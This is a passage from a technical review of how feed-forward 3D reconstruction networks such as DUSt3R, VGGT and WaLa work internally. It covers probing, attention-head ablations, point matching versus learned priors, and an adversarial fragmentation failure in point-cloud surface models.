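contribution = 100 × (sum of reductions at layers of that type) / (error after the encoder − error at the end).

The following invented example has two blocks and an error that falls from 0.50 to 0.10.

| Layer | Error after it | Reduction |
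|---|---|---|
| Single-view attention 1 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Cross-view attention 1 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| MLP 1 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Single-view attention 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Cross-view attention 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MLP 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Cross-view attention contributes 0.28 of the total reduction of 0.40, or 70%. Single-view attention contributes 35% and the MLPs −5%. The contributions always add up to 100%, but one type can exceed 100% if it undoes an increase caused by another. The measure also ignores work that only helps later, such as when a layer prepares information for the next one to use.

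### Easy pairs settle sooner than hard ones

Most layers of the multi-view transformer reduced the overall error on average. A probe could already recover good geometry for the reference view straight after the encoder, and those points hardly moved afterwards. This suggests that the encoder largely estimates depth and focal length from the image alone. The second view's points, however, started in the wrong place and moved roughly as a rigid body towards the right one over several blocks.

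How quickly they moved depended on the image pair. Gaubil and colleagues ranked the 500 test pairs by each model's final error and compared the easiest 100 with the hardest 100. At each block, they measured the share of points within 5% of their position in the last probe's reconstruction. For DUSt3R's easy pairs, this share rose from 5% to nearly 50% after the first block. For the hard pairs, it was less than half as high after the first block and didn't catch up until the last. Images of a plain room or corridor lined up after one round of attention, while cluttered scenes took three to six blocks. Two views of a tree stump from opposite sides never aligned correctly.

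Gaubil and colleagues compare the network's depth to a budget of steps, of which difficult scenes use more. Their measurement supports a weaker claim, because it tracks how close each layer's reconstruction is to the final one, whether or not the final one is correct. Hard image pairs are defined as those with the largest final errors, so for some of them the network is settling slowly on a wrong reconstruction.

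### Cross-view attention places the view, and single-view attention repairs its shape

Cross-view attention accounted for about 70% of the reduction in between-view error in all three models. Single-view attention accounted for close to 100% or more of the reduction in aligned error for the second view.

One DUSt3R example shows how the cross-view and single-view layers interact. Before any information passes between the images, the second view's wall is straight but in the wrong place. The first cross-view layer moves the wall close to where it belongs but bends it, and the next single-view layer straightens it again. Single-view layers can therefore contribute more than 100% of the net improvement in shape, because they also undo distortion that cross-view layers introduce. The same division of labour appeared with DUSt3R probes trained on another dataset, BlendedMVS, and when VGGT received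 four views.

To test what DUSt3R uses, rather than what can be decoded from it, Gaubil and colleagues blurred the attention of one layer at a time by mixing its weights with uniform ones, so that each token attended more evenly to all the others. Replacing 5% of the weighting raised the between-view error by an average of 3.1% for cross-view layers and 0.4% for single-view layers. With completely uniform attention, the increases were 448% and 68%. Under the stronger edits, the most sensitive cross-view layer was in the first block, where the probes also show the largest movement.

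These results are evidence that agreement between views depends on cross-view attention picking out particular tokens. Some heads link matching patches, but this test can't show how much they matter, because it changes every head in a layer at once. The comparison with single-view attention is also imperfect because, as Gaubil and colleagues note, DUSt3R's cross-view attention is usually much sharper, so the same amount of mixing changes it more. They report only the between-view error for this test, so the evidence that shape is repaired comes only from the probes.

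### Removing the MLP layers

The MLP layers had no clear geometric role. In all three models, the probes' error on HM3D rose slightly, on average, after an MLP layer. The MLPs may do little for reconstruction, or they may do something a point-map probe can't detect. Gaubil and colleagues tested this by training smaller VGGT-style models from scratch, all with the same frozen encoder.

| Multi-view transformer | Blocks | Width | Parameters | Overall error |
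|---|---|---|---|---|
| With MLPs | 12 | 1,024 | 302 million | 0.1202 |
| MLPs removed | 12 | 1,024 | 101 million | 0.1378 |
| MLPs removed, enlarged | 24 | 1,216 | 286 million | 0.1135 |

Removing the MLPs raised the error by 14.6% and cut the number of parameters by two-thirds. An attention-only model with about the same size and computation as the original had 5.6% lower error. A multi-view transformer can therefore reconstruct scenes without MLPs, at least at this scale.

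The reason the enlarged model did better is less clear. It has twice as many blocks, so information passes between the images twice as many times. The comparison doesn't include a narrower 24-block model with MLPs, which would show how much of the gain comes from depth. The frozen encoder also keeps its own MLPs, which may already have done much of the processing that individual tokens need. The result also doesn't show that the MLPs in the original VGGT are useless, because a network trained without a component can learn to compensate in ways that a network that has already been trained can't.

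### The output head changes where geometry appears

DUSt3R's error dropped sharply as soon as information began to pass between the images, Depth Anything 3's fell gradually, and VGGT's stayed almost flat for many layers before dropping abruptly. Retraining suggested that these differences came from the output heads rather than from the models' different encoders or attention layers.

Some heads read only the last layer of the multi-view transformer, while others combine tokens from several layers. Gaubil and colleagues trained DUSt3R-style and VGGT-style models with each kind. The error came close to its final value within the first few blocks with a last-layer head, but fell more slowly with a multilayer head, especially in the VGGT-style model. The early drop remained when they trained with a last-layer head first and then switched to a multilayer head. DUSt3R was trained in that order,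 whereas VGGT and Depth Anything 3 had multilayer heads throughout training.

Gaubil and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts from intermediate layers to the head spread the work of reconstruction over the network. A multilayer head can combine parts of the reconstruction from different depths, so no early layer needs to contain all of it. Geometry can therefore appear at different depths in two models with the same layers and training images. In *MeRM*'s encoder, which has a different design, the error of similar probes was lowest at layer 14 of 24 and then rose.

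A flat stretch in a probe's curve could mean that the layers there do little, or that they prepare information the probe can't read. In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) tested the layers without probes by skipping consecutive ones in VGGT, VGGT-Ω and a related model, π³. They tried 3,018 combinations of model and run of layers. All three models tolerated the loss of a long early run or a shorter late one, but skipping the layers in between did much more damage.

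Zhang and colleagues chose which layers to remove, then added linear corrections to compensate for the missing layers. VGGT-Ω could then lose 18 of its 48 layers while its average error in camera position rose only from 0.31 to 0.33 metres. VGGT lost 10 of 48, and its error rose from 0.90 to 1.12 metres, although the error in the reconstructed surfaces barely changed. VGGT's early layers therefore seem to contribute only a little, which fits the flat curve. AVGGT keeps the early layers but replaces their global attention with attention inside each image, according to *RegimeVGGT* (2026). This suggests that much of the early exchange between images is unnecessary.

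### What the encoder has already supplied

VGGT and Depth Anything 3 build on a pretrained model, DINOv2, which learned from images without depth labels. DUSt3R builds on CroCo, which learned to fill in missing parts of one view using another. Some of the geometry that probes find in early layers may come from this pretraining.

In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how much depth information such encoders contain and how compactly they store it. They compared DINOv2 with MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, and iBOT, which combines elements of both. For each frozen encoder, they trained a linear probe, an MLP that reads one patch at a time, and a larger decoder that combines patches. The scores below are the share of pixels in indoor photographs whose predicted depth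 was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

| Encoder | Linear probe | MLP, one patch | Decoder, many patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| iBOT | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| MAE | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

A linear probe recovered nearly all the depth information that the larger decoder could get from DINOv2. Combining patches helped more with MAE, so MAE's depth information may be more spread out across the image. However, the larger decoder can also compute more of the depth itself.

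They then asked how many directions in activation space the linear probe needed. A singular value decomposition breaks the probe's weight matrix W into a ranked list of directions, the columns of a matrix V. Keeping only the first k columns, V_k, they replaced each activation h with

h_k = V_k V_kᵀ h,

which discards everything outside those k directions, and ran the original probe on the result. The probes for MAE recovered more than 98% of their full score with 32 directions, and those for DINOv2 needed 64 or more. These are small numbers, since the activations combine four layers and have 4,096 dimensions. With k random directions, or with everything except the chosen directions, the score fell below 0.18.

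The random directions control for the number of dimensions. The other control is less informative, because the original probe relies mainly on the directions that the researchers removed and was bound to do badly without them. A new probe trained on the remainder might find depth there in another form. The experiment shows that a few dozen directions are enough to read depth, but not that the encoder stores depth nowhere else. It also edits only the probe's input, so it doesn't test which directions a reconstruction model would use.

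Needing fewer directions to decode depth is not a sign of quality either. MAE's probe needed fewer than DINOv2's because it recovered only coarse depth. *CascadeJEPA* (2026) reports that the number of directions needed for 98% of I-JEPA's depth score fell from 16 to 4 between epochs 100 and 600 of pretraining, and interprets this as a possible sign of too much compression.

The encoder's depth information also varied by layer. In DINOv2, linear probes did best at layer 18 of 24 for surface orientation, layer 21 for depth and layer 24 for object categories. Training for reconstruction can change this pattern, so the pattern describes the starting point of VGGT and Depth Anything 3 better than the finished models.

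Reconstruction requires knowing how the camera moved as well as the depth within each image. In *SeeSE3*, Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether encoders capture this movement. They reduced each video frame to a single vector and tried to predict the change in camera pose from the difference between two frames' vectors. A linear probe failed on nearly every encoder. Its R² was −0.28 for DINOv2 and −0.22 for DUSt3R's encoder, which is worse than always guessing the average movement.

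When Chen and colleagues applied a small nonlinear network to each frame's vector before the subtraction, the differences tracked camera movement closely, even though the network never compared patches between frames. However, they trained and tested it on different parts of the same scenes, so it could learn what a particular room looks like from each position. A reconstruction model given two photographs of an unfamiliar room has a harder task, and the probes of Gaubil and colleagues suggest that most of the placement then happens after the encoder.

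### Is this the same as classical reconstruction?

Before networks like DUSt3R, the standard approach was Structure-from-Motion, used in programs such as COLMAP. It matches points between photographs, estimates the cameras, and triangulates the points. It then repeatedly adjusts cameras and points together to reduce the gap between where each point should appear in the photographs and where it does. The reconstructions decoded from successive layers resemble this process in some ways. They improve step by step, difficult scenes take longer, and matches between the images become more accurate.

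Gaubil and colleagues do not claim that a pass through the network is an iterative optimisation, because each layer has its own weights and may perform a different operation, whereas classical optimisation repeatedly applies the same rule. The layer-skipping results also point to a difference, since the middle layers matter much more than the early ones. However, some unevenness would be normal for an optimiser too.

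*Déjà View* (Burzio, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeating a single learned operation is enough to reconstruct a scene. It compared a model that passes its tokens through the same block up to 16 times with a version that has 16 separate blocks, using the same training data and computation. Sharing the weights raised the proportion of points within 3% of their true position from 61.1% to 66.4%. Giving the block a signal of how far through the passes it was, so that it could scale its updates accordingly, raised this to 69.2%. Repeating one operation is therefore an effective way to reconstruct a scene, but this doesn't show that DUSt3R or VGGT, whose layers have separate weights, learned to do the same operation at each layer.

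Even the model with a single repeated block differs from a classical optimiser, which should stay near its solution if it keeps running after it converges. Burzio and colleagues found that their model's activations kept growing, and that its accuracy eventually collapsed when they ran it far beyond the number of steps used in training. A version trained for exactly 12 steps already got worse at 16, with the share of accurate points falling from 67.6% to 62.9%.

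## Do reconstruction models match points between images, or guess from appearance?

Cross-view attention moves the second view into place in DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3, but the probes don't show how the network determines where that view belongs. It could find patches in the two images that show the same surface point and infer the camera's movement from them, as COLMAP does. Or it could rely on what it learned in training, such as how a room usually looks from a second position. If the network relies on matches, it should fail when nothing in the images distinguishes the right match from a wrong one. A network that relies on appearance should still give a plausible answer in that case, but be wrong when the scene is unusual.

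In *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) looked for point matching in all three models and tested whether VGGT also relies on learned guesses. They started from a rule that holds for every pair of views of a rigid scene.

### Where a match can lie

Suppose two cameras photograph the tip of a chair leg. The tip's pixel in the first image gives its direction from the first camera but not its distance. The possible positions of the tip along that direction appear in the second image as a line, called the epipolar line, so the matching pixel must lie on it.

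To turn this into an equation, let d₁ and d₂ be the directions from the two cameras to the tip, and let R and t be the rotation and translation that convert positions from the first camera's frame to the second's. Because the three lines share a plane,

d₂ · (t × R d₁) = 0.

The essential matrix, E = [t]× R, combines the rotation with the cross product, so the same condition is d₂ᵀ E d₁ = 0. Each camera also has a matrix K, containing its focal length and image centre, that converts directions into pixels. Writing a pixel as x = (u, v, 1), its direction is K⁻¹x. Substituting this for both cameras gives

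x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0, where F = K₂⁻ᵀ E K₁⁻¹.

F is the fundamental matrix, and K₂⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of K₂.

The simplest case is two identical cameras that face the same way, with the second b metres to the right of the first. There is no rotation, and t = (−b, 0, 0). If the focal length is f pixels, then

F = (b/f) × [0 0 0; 0 0 1; 0 −1 0],

with semicolons between the rows, and the condition becomes

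(b/f)(v₂ − v₁) = 0.

The match must therefore lie on the same image row. Its position along the row depends on the distance Z, because the point shifts by f b / Z pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels and cameras 20 centimetres apart, a chair three metres away shifts by 40 pixels and a chair six metres away shifts by 20. F is the same for both chairs because it depends only on the cameras, not on the depth of any point.

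The Sampson error measures how far known matches lie from the lines that an estimated F predicts. In the side-by-side example, the squared error is (v₂ − v₁)²/2, so a match two rows off has an error of about 1.4 pixels. Well-calibrated systems usually have errors below one or two pixels.

### The fundamental matrix becomes readable in the middle layers

Bratulić and colleagues trained a two-layer MLP probe at each layer to predict F for a pair of images. For VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the probe took the camera tokens as input. DUSt3R has no camera tokens, so its probe took the average of the features after each block. They trained separate probes on rendered objects from ShapeNet, photographed objects from DTU, and indoor and outdoor scenes from ETH3D and MipNeRF360.

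In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the probe's error fell sharply around layers 12 to 14 and kept falling towards the end. In DUSt3R, the error was already low in the first few blocks after the encoder and rose slightly in the last ones. A linear probe showed the same pattern with higher errors.

A true fundamental matrix has rank 2, so one of its three singular values is zero, as in the side-by-side example. The probe's training did not enforce this property, so it provides another check on the predicted matrices. Their smallest singular value came closest to zero in the same middle layers, at roughly 0.00025 of the largest, although this trend was less clean than the one in the error.

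Bratulić and colleagues chose F because none of the models learns to output it. The test is less independent for VGGT, which learns to output pose and field of view from the same camera token that the probe reads. F follows directly from the relative pose and the focal lengths, so a nonlinear probe could compute it from those quantities. The safest conclusion is that the camera tokens contain the relative pose of the two views from about layer 13 onward, but the probe can't show whether the network got that pose by matching points.

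### Attention heads that find the matching patch

Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel with their own queries, keys and values. VGGT has 16 in each of its 24 global layers, or 384 in total. For each patch in one image, Bratulić and colleagues found the patch in the other image that a given head attended to most. They counted a hit if that patch showed the same surface point.

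VGGT's strongest matching heads were in layers 10 to 16, so matching began shortly before F became readable, as one would expect if the network derives the pose from matches. Depth Anything 3 also had its matching heads in the middle layers, while DUSt3R had some in its first block, again in line with the probe results. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the same heads matched patches equally well in both directions. DUSt3R, which has a separate branch for each image, had more matching heads in one direction than in the other.

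VGGT's earlier layers match parts of the same kind, so a chair leg in one view may attend to a different leg in the other. Bratulić and colleagues measured this with pairs of photographs of different scenes, where parts can match only by kind, such as the left wings of two different birds. The features of these matching parts were most similar in the early layers and became less similar once geometric matching had emerged. Gaubil and colleagues saw the same change from semantic to geometric matches in DUSt3R's attention maps.

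Most heads do not match points between images. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAF3R*, sorted the global attention heads of VGGT, Depth Anything 3 and two similar models into four types. Correspondence heads attend to the few patches that show the same 3D location. Position heads, regardless of what the images show, follow the layout of the image grid or attend mainly to the reference image. In vertical-line heads, nearly every patch attends to the same few tokens. The majority are scanning heads, which spread their attention across all the images with no clear pattern.

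The correspondence heads were also easy to imitate. Deng and colleagues compared patches using features from the DINO encoder, which processes each image alone, and let each patch attend only to the most similar patches in every image. A small number of these patches covered most of what the full attention had picked out. Finding a match therefore relies heavily on appearance, so matching points is not really an alternative to using appearance. The important distinction is between comparing the appearance of the two images and filling in the answer from typical scenes.

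### Switching the matching heads off

To test whether the models use these heads, Bratulić and colleagues set their attention to zero and measured the Sampson error of the camera poses that the model then predicted. They did this on rendered ShapeNet objects, for which they knew every match, and made the edit at four scales:

- The whole head.
- All attention from a patch to the other image.
- Attention to a block of five by five patches around the true match.
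- Attention to the true match alone.

In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, disabling the middle-layer heads best at matching points between images raised the error so much that it amounted to complete failure. In VGGT, disabling four heads in a single layer, about 1% of its global heads, did substantial damage. Disabling heads in randomly chosen early or late layers had no significant effect. In DUSt3R, the early layers mattered most. The two broadest edits left DUSt3R without a valid camera pose in 72% of cases, so its reported errors for those edits cover only the other 28%.

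The narrower edits did less damage. When Bratulić and colleagues removed only the link to the exact match, the model partly recovered using information from neighbouring patches, and for some combinations of heads the effect was small.

These results show that the predicted poses depend on heads that match patches, but not that they depend on the matching itself, because the same heads may carry other information, as Bratulić and colleagues acknowledge. In their main comparison, the edited heads are also in the middle layers while the control heads are elsewhere, so it can't rule out that any disruption to the middle layers is harmful. The edits to single matches are better evidence, since they leave most of the head working.

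In *VGGT-Prime*, Arab, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked all 384 global heads in VGGT by the largest attention weight each one produced. This ranking agreed well with integrated-gradients estimates of each head's contribution (a rank correlation of 0.74). When they removed heads from the bottom of the ranking upwards, camera-pose accuracy barely changed at first and fell sharply only when they removed the top heads. The lowest-ranked heads, about 130 in all, did little more than average over all the tokens.

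Arab and colleagues then built a faster model that replaces such heads with a plain average and gives middle-ranked heads a form of attention that takes less compute. After further training, its reconstruction error on sequences of 500 indoor images was 0.441, compared with 0.442 for the original. Most of VGGT's global heads can therefore be removed or replaced, so the damage from losing four particular heads depends on which four are lost. But about 100 heads rank highly, and nobody has shown that all of them match patches. A closer control would disable four high-ranked heads in the same layer that don't match patches.

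### How much can matching explain in VGGT?

Gaubil and colleagues measured how often the best attention head in each model picks the correct patch in the other image. They tested indoor scenes from HM3D and single objects from two collections, GSO and DTC. They also trained smaller models from scratch to find out why the accuracies differ. In the table, cross-attention uses only the other image's tokens, while global attention uses tokens from both images.

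| Model | HM3D scenes | GSO objects | DTC objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 89.77% | 70.31% | 55.06% |
| VGGT | 37.73% | 59.33% | 47.00% |
| Depth Anything 3 | 40.22% | 52.16% | 42.77% |
| Retrained: CroCo encoder, cross-attention | 73.93% | 55.53% | 52.74% |
| Retrained: CroCo encoder, global attention | 67.92% | 50.48% | 50.13% |
| Retrained: DINOv2 encoder, cross-attention | 40.06% | 35.45% | 32.54% |
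| Retrained: DINOv2 encoder, global attention | 43.40% | 21.89% | 21.97% |

The encoder made the largest difference. CroCo's pretraining on pairs of views rewards matching, while DINOv2's pretraining does not. DUSt3R's accuracy also rose from 40% at the start of the multi-view transformer to nearly 90% after six blocks.

VGGT's 38%, which looks low for a model that is supposed to depend on matches, may understate how well it matches points. A choice counts as correct only if at least three pixels of the source patch land in the chosen patch, so a near miss scores the same as a distant one. The score also covers only one head at a time, and different heads may get different patches right.

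Finding a camera's pose doesn't take many matches either. If the focal lengths are known, five correct ones are enough. Classical programs draw small sets of matches at random, compute a pose from each set, and keep the pose that agrees with the most other matches. When 37.73% of the matches are correct, a random set of five is entirely correct with probability

0.3773⁵ ≈ 0.0076,

or about once in 131 draws, which is easy for a computer. VGGT's matches are therefore good enough in principle to place the cameras, provided that the network has some way to discount the wrong ones. No experiment has yet identified how it would do that.

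To triangulate a surface, a network needs a match for each part of it, but in HM3D the best head misses the exact patch more than half the time. VGGT may instead get the depth of many patches from its DINOv2 encoder. Matching would then explain where VGGT places each view better than it explains the shape of every surface, which would fit the division of labour found with the point-map probes.

In DUSt3R, by contrast, better matches don't seem to improve the reconstruction. Gaubil and colleagues took every cross-view head with a matching accuracy above 2% and replaced its attention with the true matches, wherever a patch had one. Doing this for either image alone made no significant difference to the reconstruction, and doing it for both made the reconstruction slightly worse. This could be because those heads mainly fetch information from matching patches and already do so well enough. It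 could also be because the rest of the network doesn't need them, although the knockout results are evidence against that. Later layers may also have adapted to the softer attention that the heads normally produce.

Nobody has reported the same swap for VGGT, where perfect matches would be a larger change. VGGT matches patches much better on isolated objects than in rooms, and Bratulić and colleagues ran their knockouts only on the objects. Knocking out four heads might matter less in rooms, where the model has fewer good matches to lose.

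### Covered patches, shadows and identical objects

A network that only compares images should lose a match when one of the two matching patches is covered. Bratulić and colleagues placed white squares over patches and their neighbors in one image of each pair, then counted how many of VGGT's attention heads still linked each covered patch to its true match. About half of the heads that had made the link before still did. VGGT's camera pose error barely rose, while it rose clearly for two pipelines that match points explicitly, one using classical SIFT features and the other the learned matcher SuperGlue.

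Bratulić and colleagues conclude that VGGT fills in the missing content, and suggest that this ability comes from DINOv2, whose training included recovering hidden patches. They warn that a network given only two images can't determine what lies behind a cover in one of them, so such matches could cause errors in a reconstruction. The result does show that VGGT doesn't ignore covered areas.

This result doesn't establish that VGGT infers what the hidden surface looks like. The two cameras in this test differed by only 10 to 25 degrees, and the covers were small. If the patches around a cover all shift slightly to the left, the covered patch has probably shifted by the same amount, so a network could locate it from geometry alone. A head that attends to nearby positions in the other image, whatever they show, would also find some correct matches. Larger covers and wider angles would separate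 these explanations, because the position of a hidden patch would be harder to work out from its neighbours.

Another test used several copies of the same object arranged in a circle. When the objects were symmetrical, such as bottles and vases, almost nothing distinguished one copy from another. With light from one side, VGGT used the shadows to recover the camera poses, while the explicit matching methods failed. When the lighting was also symmetrical, every method failed.

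The shadows are evidence that VGGT uses cues that older methods miss, but using them is not guessing, because the information is in the images. Failure on the fully symmetrical scene would not show whether a network matches or guesses, because the images fit several camera arrangements equally well and no method could recover the right one. Distinguishing the two would require looking at which wrong arrangements the network produces. A network that guesses from typical training scenes should favour certain arrangements, while one that fails to match points should produce any of the equally good ones.

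Changes in lighting give a clearer sign that VGGT compares the two images. Ordinary changes in brightness or colour made little difference, but multicoloured lighting and shadowless lighting from directly above caused more failures. These occurred mainly when Bratulić and colleagues changed the lighting in only one image. VGGT did well when both images had the same unusual lighting. If it had relied on how closely each image resembled typical scenes, it should have done worse when both images were unusual than when only one was.

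VGGT still seems to get much of its reliability from learned knowledge. It kept producing usable poses as the cameras moved further apart and the focal length varied from 24 to 100 millimetres, while the classical methods often failed. The classical methods were more precise than VGGT for close pairs of cameras facing the same way, whenever they succeeded.

### Which layers do the matching?

*RegimeVGGT* divides VGGT's 24 global layers into three bands: shallow (1 to 10), middle (11 to 18) and deep (19 to 24). To find out which layers affect the output, the researchers shuffled the keys of all the patches at one layer at a time, leaving the queries and values alone, so that each patch collected information from the wrong places. In the shallow band this made no measurable difference to the output. The effect on depth peaked near layer 14 and the effect on the camera near layer 15. Because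 the shuffle doesn't depend on anyone's choice of heads, it independently supports the claim that selective attention between patches matters most in the middle layers.

The researchers also trained linear probes for depth, surface orientation and position relative to the camera. From each probe's score they subtracted the score obtainable from six simple features of a patch: its row, column, three colour values and edge strength. The remaining score rose mainly in the middle band. This control accounts for the crudest visual cues, but the model could still estimate depth from a single image, so the rise could reflect better guesses as well as triangulation.

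Several kinds of evidence place point matching in roughly the same layers of VGGT, while signals about whether whole images belong together appear in later layers. Some researchers number layers from 0 and others from 1, so a difference of one layer between their results means little.

| Finding in VGGT | Layers |
|---|---|
| Strongest matching heads | 10–16 |
| Fundamental matrix becomes readable | 12–14 |
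| Largest effect of shuffling keys | 14 (depth), 15 (camera) |
| Layer that a classifier favours for pairs without overlap | 17 |
| Largest gap between relevant and irrelevant images | last |

The main disagreement concerns the layers on either side of the middle band. Shuffling keys in any one deep layer did little, and Bratulić and colleagues likewise found that random late layers hardly mattered. But when *RegimeVGGT* switched off global attention in all six deep layers, the camera pose score fell from 0.916 to 0.633, although the reconstructed surfaces held up. The score is the area under a curve showing the share of relative poses within each error limit, up to 30 degrees, where 1 is perfect. Letting only the camera and register tokens attend to other images in those layers raised it to 0.797. The deep layers seem able to compensate for one another, so testing one layer at a time can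 make a whole group look unnecessary.

AVGGT works without global attention in the shallow layers, but in *RegimeVGGT*, removing it made probes recover depth, orientation and position less well. This early exchange between images may therefore prepare information for the middle layers, even though scrambling it at any one layer doesn't visibly change the output.

### Recognising images that do not belong together

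A model that matches points should also be able to detect when two images share no points. Ziliotto et al. tested this with their classifier for co-visibility, or overlap between views. It makes a separate prediction from each of VGGT's frozen layers, then combines the predictions using weights specific to each pair of images. They scored it by the overlap between the predicted and true sets of connected views, where 1 is perfect. On indoor scenes from the Gibson dataset, it scored 0.85, compared with 0.50 for a simple, untrained measure of similarity between VGGT's features.

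The classifier gave almost no weight to layers 0 to 12. For pairs without overlap, it relied most on layer 17, which Ziliotto et al. call a "negative anchor". For pairs with overlap, it favoured layer 15 when given many views of the scene at once, and spread its weight over layers 18 to 23 when given only two. Overlap therefore becomes readable after matching has started, which is consistent with the network detecting overlap by finding matches.

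The evidence that layer 17 has a special role is weaker. A classifier limited to the last four layers, which exclude layer 17, still scored 0.83, and one limited to the final layer scored 0.82. One limited to the first 12 layers scored only 0.30. The information is therefore available throughout the later part of the network. Wang and colleagues also designed VGGT's dense output heads to read blocks 4, 11, 17 and 23, so training directly shapes the features there, which may be partly why the classifier favours layer 17. Ziliotto et al. describe their account of the layers as correlational, and did not edit layer 17 to test whether VGGT's output depends on it.

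Han, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers*, studied a more practical version of the problem. They mixed 30 photographs of one scene with 10, 30 or 50 photographs of other places and compared the images' features at each layer. The gap between the features of relevant and irrelevant images grew with depth up to the last layer. A single similarity threshold on that layer's features identified 94% of the irrelevant images in a dataset of casual photographs called On-the-Go and 98.5% in ETH3D, but only 59% in RobustNeRF.

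Some of this could come from general visual similarity rather than geometry. Features from DINOv3, which learned from images without 3D training, caught at most 26% of the irrelevant images in any dataset. MegaLoc, a place-recognition network, caught 42% in the On-the-Go dataset with one fixed setting. It caught 92% after Han and colleagues tuned it using the true number of relevant images, so part of VGGT's advantage is that it doesn't need tuning for each dataset.

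VGGT does not make full use of this information. On the On-the-Go photographs, its error in camera position roughly doubled, from 0.079 to 0.156, as the number of irrelevant images rose from 10 to 50. When Han and colleagues removed the images that failed the threshold and ran the model again, the average error across the three mixtures fell from 0.121 to 0.058. If the separation is clearest only in the last layer, the irrelevant images have already been included in the matching several layers earlier, which may explain why VGGT needs the second run.

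## Point-cloud-to-surface models: one failure traced to one activation

Disabling attention heads in VGGT showed that its camera poses depend on a few of them, but did not show which information in those heads matters. Causal analysis has been more precise for models that start from measured 3D points instead of photographs. A depth sensor or laser scanner produces a point cloud, a set of positions on visible surfaces, and the model has to infer the continuous surface between those points. In *From Circuits to Dynamics*, Plattner, Paischer and colleagues (2026) found that two such models can break a smooth object into a hundred or more fragments when the input points shift slightly along its surface. They call this failure Meltdown and traced it to one activation in the first denoising step.

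### How WaLa turns points into a surface

Most of the analysis concerns WaLa, a model from *Wavelet Latent Diffusion (WaLa)* (Sanghi, Khani et al., 2024). WaLa represents a shape as a signed distance field, a grid of 256 × 256 × 256 cells (16.8 million numbers). Each cell stores its distance to the nearest surface, with opposite signs inside and outside the object. A wavelet transform separates the coarse shape from the fine detail, and a separately trained network compresses the result to a 12 × 12 × 12 grid with four numbers per cell, or 6,912 in total. The diffusion model generates only this smaller grid.

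To reconstruct a surface, WaLa goes through three stages:

1. An encoder converts the point cloud into 1,024 vectors, called the conditioning.
2. A transformer with 32 blocks starts from a small grid of random noise and removes the noise over eight denoising steps. It has one token for each of the 1,728 cells.
3. A decoder expands the finished grid into a signed distance field, and a standard algorithm, marching cubes, draws a mesh where the distance is zero.

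The conditioning enters every block in two ways. The first is cross-attention, in which the grid tokens read from the 1,024 vectors and the block adds the result to the residual stream. The second is modulation, which uses the conditioning to rescale and shift the tokens before other layers process them.

### A sphere that falls apart

Plattner and colleagues began with 400 points spaced almost evenly over a sphere of radius 1, from which WaLa reconstructs a sphere. To make a second cloud, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate and moved every point back onto the sphere. They then slid each point along the surface from its first position p to its second position q:

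p(ρ) = [sin((1 − ρ)ω) p + sin(ρω) q] / sin ω,

where ω is the angle between p and q, and ρ runs from 0 to 1. Every cloud on this path lies exactly on the same sphere, so a perfect reconstruction would never change.

As ρ increased with the initial noise fixed, the output stayed in one piece, then broke up abruptly within a very narrow range of ρ. At ρ = 0.4, WaLa produced 144 pieces on average. At that value, a typical point has moved by about 5% of the radius, less than a third of the distance to its neighbours.

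Plattner and colleagues describe the shifts that cause the failure as arbitrarily small. This is true near the jump, where a cloud that works and one that fails can be arbitrarily similar, but other working clouds may need a larger shift before they fail.

To find out how common such jumps are, they ran an adversarial search on real objects. For each object, they looked for the fewest points that still gave a connected surface, jittered those points along the surface, and searched for the smallest shift that broke the output. WaLa failed on 926 of 1,030 scanned household objects from the GSO dataset (89.9%) and on 352 of 381 jet-engine brackets from the SimJEB dataset (92.4%). A related model, Make-A-Shape, failed on all 130 household objects and all 30 brackets tested.

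These rates measure how often a search for failures succeeds, so ordinary scans should fail less often. The search uses as few points as possible, and in a test on one bracket the failure was most common with sparse clouds. Sanghi and colleagues trained WaLa on clouds of 2,500 points, over six times as many as in the sphere experiment. Autodesk's *Model Card for WaLa-PC-1B* also warns of implausible shapes when the input is sparse or noisy. Meltdown may therefore be partly due to using the model outside its training conditions.

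### Uneven spacing, and what the encoder does with it

The search for a cause followed the order of computation, starting with the input. Plattner and colleagues measured how unevenly the points were spaced using the Riesz energy,

E = Σ 1 / ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖²,

summed over all pairs of different points. Two points 0.2 apart add 25 to the sum, and two points 0.1 apart add 100, so crowding raises the energy quickly. They then calculated by what fraction each cloud's energy exceeded that of the evenly spaced cloud.

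They generated 1,437 clouds of 400, 500 or 600 points and ran WaLa on each with five different initial noises. For clouds of 400 points, none of the 675 runs with an excess below 0.01 broke, while 762 of the 765 runs with an excess above 0.20 did. The chance of breaking reached one half at an excess of about 0.07.

Crowding therefore predicts the failure very well. But the clouds with the highest energy also tend to be those whose points moved furthest, which makes it harder to tell whether crowding or displacement is responsible. Rotating the whole evenly spaced cloud would help separate the two, because every point would move while the energy stayed the same.

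To test the role of crowding another way, Plattner and colleagues used a standard algorithm to spread the points out again, but the surface stayed broken. The algorithm only reduced the energy from about 237,000 to 158,000, compared with 113,000 for the even cloud. The remaining excess of 0.39 is well inside the range where nearly every cloud fails, so the result is weak evidence about whether spreading the points fully evenly would have helped.

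Plattner and colleagues then measured how much the encoder's activations for each cloud differed from those for the evenly spaced cloud. In the layers that process each point separately, this difference was about six times as large for clouds that later broke as for those that didn't. After the layer that pools the points together, the ratio fell to a little over two and stayed there up to the final conditioning.

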